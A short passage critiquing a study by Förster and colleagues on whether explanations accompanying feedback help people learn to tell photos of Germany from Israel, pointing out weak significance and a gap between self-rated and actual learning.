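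Among the 233 people who had never visited Germany or Israel, those who received explanations found the feedback more informative, by 0.29 standard deviations. People who found it more informative also said they had learned more. Among the 340 who had visited at least one of the countries, explanations made almost no difference to how informative the feedback seemed. Förster and colleagues conclude that explanations help people with less prior knowledge to learn. However, the difference in effect between the two groups may be due to chance, since a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.13.

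The number of correct guesses measures learning better than people's own ratings, but it includes guesses from the first photo onwards, so it doesn't show improvement over the ten rounds. Participants averaged 5.3 correct guesses out of ten. Those with explanations averaged only about a quarter of a correct guess more than those without, which is not a significant difference. Förster and colleagues nevertheless describe a positive effect on performance, based on results for the two subgroups that are significant only at the 10% level.

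How much people thought they had learned correlated at 0.66 with how informative they found the feedback, but at only 0.06 with how many photos they got right.
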